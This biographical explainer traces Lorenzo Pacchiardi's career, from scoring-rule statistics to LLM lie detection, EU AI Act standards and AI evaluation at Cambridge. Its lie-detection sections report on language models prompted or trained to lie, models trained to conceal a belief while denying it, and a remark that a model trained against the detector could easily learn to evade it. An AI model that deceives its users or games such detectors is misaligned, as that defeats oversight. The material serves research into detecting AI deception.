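# Lorenzo Pacchiardi: from statistics at Oxford to AI evaluation research at Cambridge

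## Who is Lorenzo Pacchiardi, and what did he work on in his doctorate?

Lorenzo Pacchiardi is a statistician, trained first as a physicist in Italy and France, who studies how to measure what AI systems can do. In 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page listed him as an Assistant Research Professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. His Oxford doctoral thesis, dated 2022, deals with statistical models that a computer can simulate but whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Before moving to Cambridge he worked on lie detection in language models with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, and on technical standards for the EU's AI Act at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. In August 2023 he announced that he would join the Leverhulme Centre that October. He has worked there with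 José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke on evaluating AI. His recent work also covers EU regulation and continual learning, in which a deployed system's behaviour changes through the experience it gathers in use. The essay *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* uses three levels of continual learning from a 2026 paper by him and his colleagues.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on a large amount of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers often score LLMs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Benchmarks are one tool of AI evaluation, the broader activity of measuring what AI systems can do, tend to do and may do wrong. Pacchiardi's doctorate was in mathematical statistics, not LLMs or AI evaluation, but it centred on how to score a prediction that gives a range of possible outcomes once the actual outcome is known, a problem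 that AI evaluators also face.

### From physics to statistics

Pacchiardi earned a bachelor's degree in Physical Engineering from the Politecnico di Torino, then an MSc in Physics of Complex Systems from the Politecnico and the Université Paris-Sud. He did his master's thesis research at LightOn, a machine learning start-up in Paris, according to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

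At Oxford he belonged to the Oxford-Warwick Statistics Programme, a joint doctoral programme. His supervisors were Geoff Nicholls at Oxford and Ritabrata Dutta at Warwick. He wrote on his student page, *Lorenzo Pacchiardi*, that he did most of his work with Dutta, and the author lists of his papers are consistent with this. His thesis, *Statistical inference in generative models using scoring rules* (2022), is in Oxford's archive, with a deposit date of 3 July 2023. The research was under way by January 2021, when he and Dutta submitted a paper from it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

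### Simulators without a likelihood

Many scientific models are computer programs. A geneticist who wants to know how strongly natural selection favours a gene variant can write a program that starts with a population, simulates its reproduction under a chosen strength of selection and some chance, and prints the variant's frequency every ten generations. Estimating the strength of selection from real frequencies is much harder than running the program, because the standard method needs the likelihood, which is the probability that the model, with a given parameter value, assigns to the observed data. Here the likelihood is a sum over every history the population could have had between observations, and there are far too many histories to add up.

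The standard method in question is Bayes' rule. The statistician starts from a prior, which says how plausible each parameter value θ was before the data came in, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data y. The result is the posterior:

π(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) · p(y | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". In most real problems nobody can write the posterior down in full, so statisticians explore it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step, this algorithm proposes a new parameter value, compares the prior times the likelihood there with the same product at the current value, and uses the comparison to decide whether to move. The unknown constant of proportionality cancels in the comparison, but the likelihood, p(y | θ), must be computed at every step. Bayes' rule still holds for a simulator, but this algorithm can't be used because the simulator's likelihood can't be computed.

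Likelihood-free inference, also called simulation-based inference, covers methods that avoid computing the likelihood. A popular one, Approximate Bayesian Computation (ABC), runs the simulator at many parameter values and favours those whose output is close to the data. Two long records almost never match point by point, so ABC usually compares a few summary statistics, such as the average and variance. The answer then depends on how well those statistics were chosen. Bayesian synthetic likelihood, another established method, fits a normal distribution to the simulated summaries and uses its density in place of the likelihood.

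In *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference*, the paper they had submitted in January 2021, Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022) used a neural network for part of this task. They trained the network to represent an exponential family, a class of distributions in which a fixed number of summary statistics contains all the information in the data about the parameter. They used score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density and so doesn't need the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

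That is still an attempt to rebuild the likelihood. Pacchiardi's work on scoring rules, which gave the thesis its title, does without it.

### A scoring rule in the likelihood's place

A scoring rule takes a predicted distribution P and the observed outcome y and returns a number S(P, y) that grades the prediction. In these papers, lower is better. The rule is proper if no prediction scores better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other prediction scores worse on average.

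Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta (2023), in *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference*, a preprint whose first version dates from April 2021, relied mainly on two such rules. One is the energy score, which for a single measured quantity (and with its exponent set to 1, as they set it) reads:

S(P, y) = 2 · E|X − y| − E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from P, and E stands for the average over such draws. The formula doubles the average distance between prediction and outcome, then subtracts the average distance between two predictions. Averaging these distances over a few hundred simulator runs gives an unbiased estimate of the score without requiring a likelihood.

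The subtraction rewards spread, and without it a correct simulator can tie with one that always returns the same value. Suppose the true process yields 1 or 3 with equal chance. A simulator that always returns 2 is at distance 1 from every outcome. The correct simulator is also at distance 1 on average, since its draws are at distance 0 half the time and 2 the other half. But its draws also differ from each other by 1 on average, so its score is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. The simulator that always returns 2 has no spread to subtract, so it scores 2, which is worse because lower scores are better.

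Their other rule, the kernel score, has the same structure but measures similarity between points with a function called a kernel. The energy score is the kernel score for one particular choice of kernel.

To get from a score to a posterior, the authors used generalized Bayesian inference, a framework that Bissiri and colleagues set out in 2016. It replaces the likelihood with the exponential of a negative loss. With a scoring rule as the loss, and observations y₁ to yₙ, the scoring-rule posterior is:

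π_S(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) · exp(−w · Σ S(P_θ, yᵢ))

P_θ is the distribution of the simulator's output at parameter value θ, and w is a positive number called the learning rate. When the score is the negative log-likelihood and w is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

### A worked example

Suppose two simulators have equal prior probability. Simulator A returns 1 or 3 with equal chance, and simulator B likewise returns 4 or 6. The observation is 2.

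| | 2 · E\|X − 2\| | E\|X − X′\| | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulator B | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The scores differ by 4, so with w = 1 the odds in favour of A are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which makes A about 98 per cent probable. With w = 0.5 the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, which makes A about 88 per cent probable. With w = 2 they are e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1.

The data and the scoring rule are the same each time, and A is always favoured, but w changes how strongly. The effect grows with the number of observations because their scores add up. Ten observations of 2 give odds of e⁴⁰ at w = 1 and e²⁰ at w = 0.5. In ordinary Bayesian inference, w can't be chosen, because probability theory fixes the weight of the likelihood at one.

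The odds also depend on the data's units. Converting the data from metres to centimetres multiplies both scores by 100 and raises the odds at w = 1 from e⁴ to e⁴⁰⁰, although it adds no information. A likelihood ratio would not change. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their posterior, like other loss-based methods, depends on the coordinates used to record the data. So a value of w makes sense only for a given problem in given units.

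Pacchiardi, Khoo and Dutta did not offer a rule for choosing w, so users of the method have to decide how confident its answer should be. In the published version of *Generalized Bayesian likelihood-free inference* (*Electronic Journal of Statistics*, 2024), they point to a large and continuing literature on the choice of w and argue that different uses call for different methods. Where their own experiments needed posteriors of similar scale, they tuned w by hand or used an existing method.

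### What the method gains and gives up

One gain is resistance to outliers. Suppose a broken instrument reports 1,000 instead of 2. Simulator A now scores 1,995 and B scores 1,989, so the reading favours B by e⁶, about 400 to 1. No single reading can shift the odds between these two simulators by more than that at w = 1. If the simulators were replaced by normal distributions with the same centres and spreads (2 and 5, standard deviation 1), the same reading would favour B under Bayes' rule by a factor of roughly e²⁹⁹⁰, and no realistic amount of good data could undo that. The 2023 preprint gives a general bound on the influence of outliers for both the energy and the kernel score. The journal version leaves the full derivation to Pacchiardi's thesis.

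The worked example also shows the most basic objection to the method. Neither simulator can ever produce a 2, so the likelihood of the observation is zero under both, and Bayes' rule can't compare them. The scoring rule still gives 55 to 1 because it uses outcomes that did not occur, measuring how far each simulator's draws fall from the observation and from one another. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data provide about a parameter is in their likelihood. A posterior built on the energy score violates that principle. ABC also violates it in practice, since it too relies on near misses, but it can approach the ordinary posterior as the tolerance for mismatch shrinks. The scoring-rule posterior would still differ from the ordinary one even with unlimited computing.

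Pacchiardi and colleagues justify the update on other grounds. It has a well-defined target, the parameter value with the lowest expected score, which is the true value if the scoring rule is strictly proper and the model is correct. It also keeps a property that Bayesians value, that the final belief doesn't depend on the order in which observations arrive. A scientist who has a simulator but no likelihood, and some doubt about the simulator, has little reason to insist on the principle, but these grounds won't satisfy someone who sees the posterior as the uniquely rational state of belief.

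A more practical weakness, according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, is that a 95 per cent interval from the scoring-rule posterior does not in general contain the true value in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments, even with unlimited data, a strictly proper rule and a correct model. Synthetic likelihood and one form of ABC can achieve this coverage under some conditions on the summary statistics. Tuning w can fix the problem when there is one parameter, but generally not when there are several, because w stretches or shrinks the whole posterior at once and cannot correct its shape. The researchers mention a recent calibration method that might help, but leave it to future work.

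The two versions also differ in what they claim is new. The preprint presents a new formulation of likelihood-free inference that extends MMD-Bayes, an existing method that corresponds to the kernel score. The journal article credits the scoring-rule posterior to earlier work by other statisticians; its own claimed contributions are applying that posterior to simulators and computing it efficiently. This second account is more modest and emphasizes the computation, where the paper's results are strongest.

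### Making it run

The scoring-rule posterior cannot be sampled exactly, because the score can only be estimated. A simple solution is pseudo-marginal MCMC, which runs the simulator a number of times at each proposed parameter value, estimates the score from those runs, and then accepts or rejects the proposal as usual. This introduces an error, since the exponential of a noisy estimate does not average out to the exponential of the true score. Pacchiardi and his coauthors prove that the error vanishes as the number of runs per step grows.

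Pseudo-marginal MCMC works for any simulator, but when there are many observations, the posterior shrinks to a narrow peak. The algorithm then rejects nearly every proposal and can stay at one value for a long time. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore turned to stochastic-gradient MCMC, which follows the slope of the posterior with some added noise and never rejects a step. This method requires calculating how the simulator's output changes when the parameter changes slightly. Automatic differentiation software, which is also used to train neural networks, can do this if the simulator is written in it. The method also requires unbiased estimates of the slope, which are available for the energy and kernel scores but not for synthetic likelihood.

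For a realistic test, they applied their method to Lorenz96, a chaotic model from meteorology, and compared their posterior with ABC's. They then replaced part of the model's equations with a neural network and inferred the network's parameters, a problem with too many dimensions for samplers that do not use gradients. They report that their method scaled to larger samples than its rivals and worked on the raw data, whereas the other methods needed suitable summary statistics. Simulators that apply thresholds or return whole numbers have no usable gradient, so they still require the slower algorithm.

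### Generative networks and forecasts

Besides scientific simulators, the thesis covers generative networks, which are neural networks that turn random noise into samples such as images or weather maps. Pacchiardi points out that, as with a simulator, one can draw samples from the network but cannot compute the probability of any given output. The network's parameters lack the physical meaning that a simulator's usually have, but the same scoring rules apply to both.

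Researchers usually train such a network adversarially, alongside a second network that learns to tell real data from generated data. The generator learns to produce samples that the second network classifies as real. A scoring rule makes the second network unnecessary. Researchers draw several samples from the generator, compute their energy score against the real data, and adjust the generator's weights to lower that score. Pacchiardi and Dutta (2022) applied this method to the original problem in *Likelihood-Free Inference with Generative Neural Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, training a network to produce approximate posterior draws for a simulator.

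They used the same idea for forecasting in a paper published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in March 2024. A forecasting network takes the recent past and random noise as input, and running it repeatedly gives a range of possible futures. To train it, they score this range against what happened next, move one step forward in time and repeat, then add up the scores. Statisticians call this sum a prequential score, short for "predictive sequential". Pacchiardi describes his doctoral work on forecasting as having applications to meteorology, and he also built his methods on concepts from weather forecasting. His interest in these topics continued after his doctorate, and CHIA, the Cambridge centre for human-inspired AI where he is an affiliated fellow, lists simulation-based inference and probabilistic forecasting among his research topics, along with the evaluation of language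 models.

### Who has used it since

The prequential score was later used in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning*, Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2024) have a program learn a generative network of its surroundings while acting in them. After each stretch of experience, they update a posterior over the network's parameters, using the prequential score in place of the likelihood. They then draw several versions of the surroundings from that posterior and pick the behaviour that earns the most reward on average across them. Thompson sampling, the older method they extend, uses a single draw, which makes its choices noisier. They prove an asymptotic result for the posterior, but their theory of the learning method covers only a finite set of actions, and they support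 its extension to continuous actions only with experiments.

The next application was in population genetics, the source of the opening example. In *Signature-Informed Selection Detection*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the strength of selection at two or three neighbouring sites on a chromosome at once, which is difficult because selection at one site also changes how common variants at nearby sites are. They chose a kernel score designed for time series and applied the method to simulated populations and to data from yeast and fruit flies. They preferred it to ABC because ABC's guarantee of converging on the right answer depends on conditions on the summary statistics that are hard to check, while it is easier to verify that a scoring rule is strictly proper. They sampled with the pseudo-marginal algorithm and set w to 1 unless they stated otherwise, so the width of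 their posteriors depends largely on a convention.

Both papers show that the method works on problems very different from weather models. They are weak evidence that statisticians outside the original group have adopted it, because Dutta, Pacchiardi's supervisor, co-wrote both, and Sherman Khoo, the second author of the original method, co-wrote the genetics paper. However, Yuehao Xu and Andreas Futschik, two of the five people who wrote the genetics paper, work at the Johannes Kepler University in Linz and had no part in the original.

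## How did he move from statistics into AI safety and AI policy?

Before moving to Cambridge in October 2023, Pacchiardi worked on lie detection with Owain Evans and on standards at the Future of Life Institute. He mentions both on his website but gives no dates, so it is unclear which came first or whether they overlapped. He doesn't explain there why he left statistics, though he calls himself "deeply interested in AI policy", particularly at the EU level.

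At least some of the work with Evans took place between March and September 2023, because some of the experiments use Vicuna, a language model from that March, and the paper came out that September. Pacchiardi seems to have done this work through MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors. MATS's page on the paper lists him, Alex Chan and Ilan Moscovitz as MATS fellows. According to MATS's *Owain Evans* page, Evans has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programmes. The Org, a business directory and a weaker source, lists Pacchiardi as a research fellow of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. MATS began under that initiative, so this is probably the same fellowship. The paper's acknowledgements thank three people for feedback but mention no funder, and his profiles don't mention funding for either engagement.

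### Telling a lie from a mistake

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) marks Pacchiardi's change of field. He, Chan, Sören Mindermann, Moscovitz, Alexa Pan, Yarin Gal, Evans and Jan Brauner built a lie detector for language models that needs no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of the true answer. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in January 2024. According to a note on the first page, Pacchiardi, Chan and Brauner contributed equally, and Evans and Brauner shared senior authorship. The note doesn't list who did which tasks, but the code and data are in Pacchiardi's GitHub account.

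A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't have the right one, so the researchers count a wrong answer as a lie only if the same model answers the question correctly under ordinary conditions. GPT-3.5, for example, can name the capital of France, but it answered "New York City" when told to lie. If a model also fails the plain question, the researchers leave that question out for that model. They started from more than 20,000 questions on subjects including general knowledge, arithmetic and translation. As a control, they added facts that nobody could know, such as the weekday on which Thucydides was born, and supplied an answer in the prompt. A model that then gave a different answer was clearly contradicting the prompt.

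Many definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive. Pacchiardi and colleagues left this out because it is unclear what intention means for a language model. In the conference version, they added the condition that the model has some incentive to give a false answer.

### Forty-eight questions

The detector starts from the idea that a model that has just lied will behave differently in the rest of the conversation. After a suspected lie, the researchers put 48 yes/no questions to the model, the same ones every time:

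- 24 have to do with lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?"
- 10 are factual, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?"
- 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no, or a question in an invented language.

They ask each question directly after the suspected lie, note the answer, and reset the conversation before asking the next one. This keeps one answer from influencing another. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics, then turns the answers a₁ to a₄₈ into a probability:

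P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁a₁ + … + w₄₈a₄₈)))

The constant b and the weights w are the values that best separate known lies from known honest answers in the training data. A single answer can be useful even if it is weak evidence, and the classifier adds up the evidence from many answers. When Pacchiardi and colleagues discussed the paper on a forum, one of them gave figures for the question "Is the previous statement accurate?" On one dataset, lying models answered yes 73 per cent of the time and honest models 95 per cent. A yes is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, but a no is about five times as likely from a lying model (27 per cent against 5).

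This approach resembles Pacchiardi's doctoral work, although the paper doesn't draw the connection. In both cases he learns about a system only from its outputs and summarizes them in a short list of numbers. He did this in his doctoral work because nobody could calculate the likelihood of his simulators. A language model does compute a probability for each word, but an outsider may not have access to it.

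### How well it worked in 2023

Pacchiardi and his co-authors trained the detector only on GPT-3.5, using 70 per cent of a set of 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers and keeping the rest for testing. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new questions to GPT-3.5, the detector reached at least 0.98 with any one of its three kinds of question alone. They then applied the full detector, without retraining, to other lies and other models.

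| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, topics absent from training | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, role-play with a motive to lie | 0.76 |
| Earlier examples in the prompt always have "(A)" as the answer | 0.69 |
| User suggests a wrong answer and the model agrees | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, four versions trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B, told to lie | 0.88 |
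| Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions trained to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The transfer to other models surprised the authors, who say they don't fully understand it. But the detector did best on lies that someone had ordered or trained the model to tell. It was much weaker in the role-play tests, such as one where a salesperson has to sell a phone with a poor battery. It was worse than chance when the model merely agreed with the user, even though the abstract lists such sycophantic lies among the detector's successes. The abstract's claim depends on a second version of the detector, which uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" rather than the answers. This version reached 0.74 on the same test, but not every provider reveals those probabilities.

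### What the detector picks up

Further experiments suggest that the detector measures whether the model is likely to go on lying. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. When they gave a model only the instruction to lie, with no question or answer after it, the detector raised a false alarm. They also tried two almost identical instructions to stop lying. The detector ranked the two correctly but greatly overstated the risk of further lies. It predicted a 76 per cent chance after one instruction, when the model lied 28 per cent of the time, and a 17 per cent chance after the other, when the model lied 1 per cent of the time. (The preprint swaps the 28 and 1 per cent figures, which one of the authors corrected on the forum.)

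In the same discussion, an author agreed with a reader that the method detects whether a text puts the model in a "lying mood". He also warned that a model trained against the detector would very easily learn to fool it, because it would only need to learn the right answers to a fixed list of questions.

The main limitation acknowledged in the paper is the need to choose a threshold. A high AUC means that lies tend to score above honest answers, but a user still has to decide what score counts as a lie. One threshold would have worked in many of the experiments, but others needed a different one. Finding it takes examples already known to be lies or honest answers, which a user facing an unfamiliar model usually won't have.

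### Tests on newer models

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the method on much newer models in June 2026. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used the version that reads probabilities and retrained it for every model, which should have made its task easier than in 2023. They set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of a set of ordinary replies. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

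The method still worked when a prompt induced the lie. Its accuracy across 31 open-weight models tended to rise with the model's capability, and its median accuracy on the models most relevant to the next test was 0.85. The researchers trained 13 models to conceal something for that test. One assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so they could be fairly confident the denial was a lie.

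On these models, the median balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so a faint signal remained, but it was of no use at the chosen threshold. Training was not the only cause, because the method also did poorly when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender. Hiding a single fact while being otherwise honest may not give a model a general tendency to lie, but the method's 2023 score of 0.98 on lies about one topic suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

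The best result, 0.82, came from another language model that read the reasoning of the model being tested, but the researchers warn that their selection of cases favoured this method. Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

A competition in July 2026 gave a similar result. Its organisers used the unrelated-questions method as a baseline. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the method's AUC averaged 0.567 across three model families and two datasets. A language model that judged the conversations averaged 0.758, and EleutherAI's best entry without access to the suspect model's internals reached 0.926. The 2023 finding about prompted lies has held up on newer models, but the method is poor at detecting a model that has learned to hide something.

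### Standards for the AI Act

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure or test. Technical standards are meant to supply such details. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing them. *AI standards for EU projects* (di Francesco, 2024) lists risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity and quality management among their subjects.

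Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance another way. The people who write the standards therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice. The Future of Life Institute still takes part in this work, and its *Tim Schreier* page names him as the person who leads it.

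Pacchiardi's own contribution is unclear. His profiles at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, mention the standards work in a single phrase. The Org lists him as an AI standards consultant. None of the three lists a standard he worked on, a committee he sat on or a document he wrote. If he finished this work before moving to Cambridge, the Act was still a draft at the time.

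### The "therapeutic purposes" exemption

On 1 February 2024, Pacchiardi announced *The therapeutic caveat*, an op-ed he had co-written on OECD.AI. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. *The therapeutic caveat* objected to an exemption, quoted from what it called the law's final draft, for systems meant for "approved therapeutic purposes" and used with specific informed consent.

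They accepted that persuasion can have a place in therapy, for example in helping patients keep to a treatment. But they worried that neither the Act nor the EU's medical device rules defined "therapeutic purposes". A company could interpret the term broadly, or put a therapeutic claim in its terms of service, and then use manipulation to keep people on an app or sell them things. They pointed out that most of the more than 10,000 mental health apps on the market had no clinical validation.

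They mainly proposed a definition. They also suggested that companies describe in writing how their system persuades people and why the therapy needs it, support this with evidence, and submit it to a portal where the public could see which systems had approval. They thought an existing rule on software made it highly unlikely that a manipulative therapy system would fall into the lowest class of medical device, which manufacturers can certify themselves, but they wanted to make sure of it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had already cautioned against the exemption because of the lack of regulation of digital therapeutics.

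The final Act has no such exemption in the article that bans manipulation. Recital 29 contains a related passage, but recitals are explanatory text that guides interpretation and cannot create an exemption. Under the recital, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the ban should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows the applicable law and medical standards. This is narrower than the clause the op-ed attacked, since a company's stated purpose and a user's consent are no longer enough. The op-ed probably did not cause this change, because negotiators had already reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023.

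Under the European Commission's guidelines on the banned practices, calling a product therapy also doesn't exempt it. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, adds that the ban can also apply to general-purpose systems not marketed as therapy. The Act did not adopt the op-ed's other proposals, which were to define medical treatment and to set up a public list of approved therapeutic systems.

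## What has he done at Cambridge, and with whom?

At the Leverhulme Centre, Pacchiardi joined José Hernández-Orallo and Lucy Cheke in the Kinds of Intelligence research programme, which studies AI systems with methods psychologists developed for people and animals. Konstantinos Voudouris, then a member, explained the approach in a blog post on which Pacchiardi gave feedback. Voudouris retells an 1892 account of a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or learned by trial and error. An experimenter can learn more by changing the door slightly, because a cat that understands latches should still manage it, while one that learned by trial and error probably won't. Researchers have done something similar with language models. Several models correctly inferred that a person who reads "chocolate" on a closed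 bag of popcorn will expect chocolate, but they gave the same answer when the bag was transparent.

Cheke, a psychologist, brings expertise in comparative psychology, the study of how behaviour and thinking differ between species. The group's Animal-AI Environment is a virtual laboratory with tests taken from research on animals and very young children, such as keeping track of a hidden object. The tests don't use language, so they also suit AI systems that can't use it. Hernández-Orallo's expertise is in measuring machine intelligence, the subject of his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. According to his website, he is a Director of Research at the centre, on partial leave from a professorship in Valencia.

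The two lead CAPAIBLE, the Cognition And Predictability in AI Behaviour Laboratory for Evaluation. The projects on CHIA's *Cognitive AI* page include Animal AI and one that compares AI capabilities with the requirements of human jobs. Pacchiardi's affiliated fellowship at CHIA therefore connects him to the same people.

His other recurring co-authors are John Burden and Marko Tešić, who work at the Leverhulme Centre, and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, who is at Hernández-Orallo's university in Valencia.

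### Why an average is not enough

Most of Pacchiardi's early Cambridge papers are about whether anyone can predict which tasks an AI system will get right. A benchmark score doesn't show this. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that scored 79.8 per cent on problems from a US mathematics competition. That score is the same whether the next problem is the easiest in the set or the hardest.

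For some uses, knowing where a system fails matters more than knowing how often. Suppose one self-driving system detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night, while another makes fewer mistakes overall but makes them at random. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argue in *PredictaBoard* that the first is safer because the driver knows when to take over. People are poor at predicting where LLMs will fail. In one test the paper cites, human guesses about which questions GPT-4 would get right were only marginally better than chance.

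In 2022, before Pacchiardi joined the centre, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and Wout Schellaert proposed using another model, which they called an assessor, to estimate the probability that an AI system will succeed on a new instance, meaning a single task or test question. The assessor learns from the system's past successes and failures. Unlike the lie detector, which was applied after a model had answered, the assessors in Pacchiardi's papers use only the question, so a user can send a risky question to a person or a better model before the first model answers.

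### Predicting a new model from 100 questions

An ordinary assessor works for only one LLM, so when a company replaces that LLM, someone has to test the new version on a large set of questions and train another assessor. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) asked whether results from older models could reduce this work.

Their "generic" assessor takes as input an embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and the LLM's record of right and wrong answers on a small reference set. The assessor learns from the results of many older LLMs how these inputs relate to success on questions outside the reference set. To apply it to a new LLM, the user only has to run that LLM on the reference set.

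The researchers tested this on two collections. For the larger one, they assembled 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets and ran 14 OpenAI models on them. They trained the assessor on eight models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations, used two more to choose its settings, and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded Pacchiardi's work on the paper, and OpenAI provided computing support.

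Performance levelled off at about 100 reference questions. On new questions of familiar kinds, the generic assessor was only slightly worse than one trained on the new model's full results, which covered more than 26,000 questions in the larger collection. Comparing 100 with 26,000 overstates the saving, because an assessor trained on a random 3,000 of the questions did almost as well as one trained on all of them. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as the several elaborate methods the researchers tried.

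All the assessors, including those trained on the new model's full results, became much less reliable on kinds of question absent from the training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs are inherently hard to predict, but they acknowledge that their description of the questions may have been too poor. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The newest model they tested dates from January 2024, so the measured accuracies are out of date.

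### Right answers for the wrong reason

If a model succeeded because of a quirk in the test, its success is a poor guide to how it will do on new tasks. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended cues from his questioners. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for similar cues in the wording of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Pacchiardi and Tešić share first authorship.

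They used logistic regression, the same simple classifier as in the lie detector. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as readability and how often single words and pairs of words occur, and had it predict the correct option. Such a classifier can't reason about law or space, so if it does well, the wording must contain clues to the answer.

The benchmarks offer different numbers of options, so the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

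κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 is perfect. With two options, a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time has a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a detectable effect. This threshold is low, since 60 per cent accuracy is enough to reach it when there are two options. But two benchmarks, one on corporate lobbying and one on spatial reasoning, exceeded 0.6. However good the model is, that is a problem for anyone using these two to measure legal or spatial reasoning.

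It is less clear whether LLMs use these cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared LLMs' accuracy on the questions the classifier got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong. The data covered 44 LLMs from 11 model families, though not every LLM had taken every test. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions the classifier got right, but after correction for the number of families tested, the smallest p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Those questions might also simply be easier. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive and say that a proper test would be to change the cues and see whether the models' answers change. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so even a firm result would not apply directly to current ones.

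### How much must an assessor reject?

Assessors need a common measure, and *PredictaBoard*, by lead author Pacchiardi and six colleagues, scores each LLM together with its assessor. If assessors were ranked on prediction alone, the assessor of an LLM that always fails would come first, because that LLM is perfectly predictable.

The user chooses an error tolerance, say 10 per cent. The researchers then look for the lowest cut-off on the assessor's predicted probability of success that keeps the error rate among accepted questions below that tolerance. The pair's score is the share of questions it accepts at that cut-off.

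Suppose an LLM would get 20 of 100 questions wrong. An assessor rejects 30 questions, including 16 of those 20. Of the 70 questions left, the LLM gets 4 wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 per cent to 4/70, or about 6 per cent. The assessor also rejects 14 questions that the LLM would have answered correctly. Rejecting 30 questions at random would remove only about 6 of the wrong answers and leave the error rate at about 20 per cent. Together, the LLM and the assessor meet an error tolerance of 10 per cent while accepting 70 per cent of the questions. To meet a tolerance of 5 per cent, the assessor would need a stricter cut-off.

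The assessor in this example is better than the researchers' own. Treated as a plain accept-or-reject rule, it has an AUC (the measure used for the lie detector) of about 0.81. The researchers paired each of 41 LLMs with 12 simple assessors and tested the 492 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. Most of the assessors were close to chance, and only a few reached an AUC near 0.7.

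The best pairs still did well at a tolerance of 20 per cent, partly because the best LLM was already right 75 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, the share of accepted questions dropped sharply. Below 5 per cent, it was close to zero for every assessor. This is a serious weakness for the high-stakes uses that motivate the work. Results were even worse on a second benchmark that the assessors had not seen in training.

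The researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It is a strictly proper scoring rule, like those in Pacchiardi's doctoral work. But it isn't suitable for comparing assessors of different LLMs, because its scale depends on how often each LLM succeeds.

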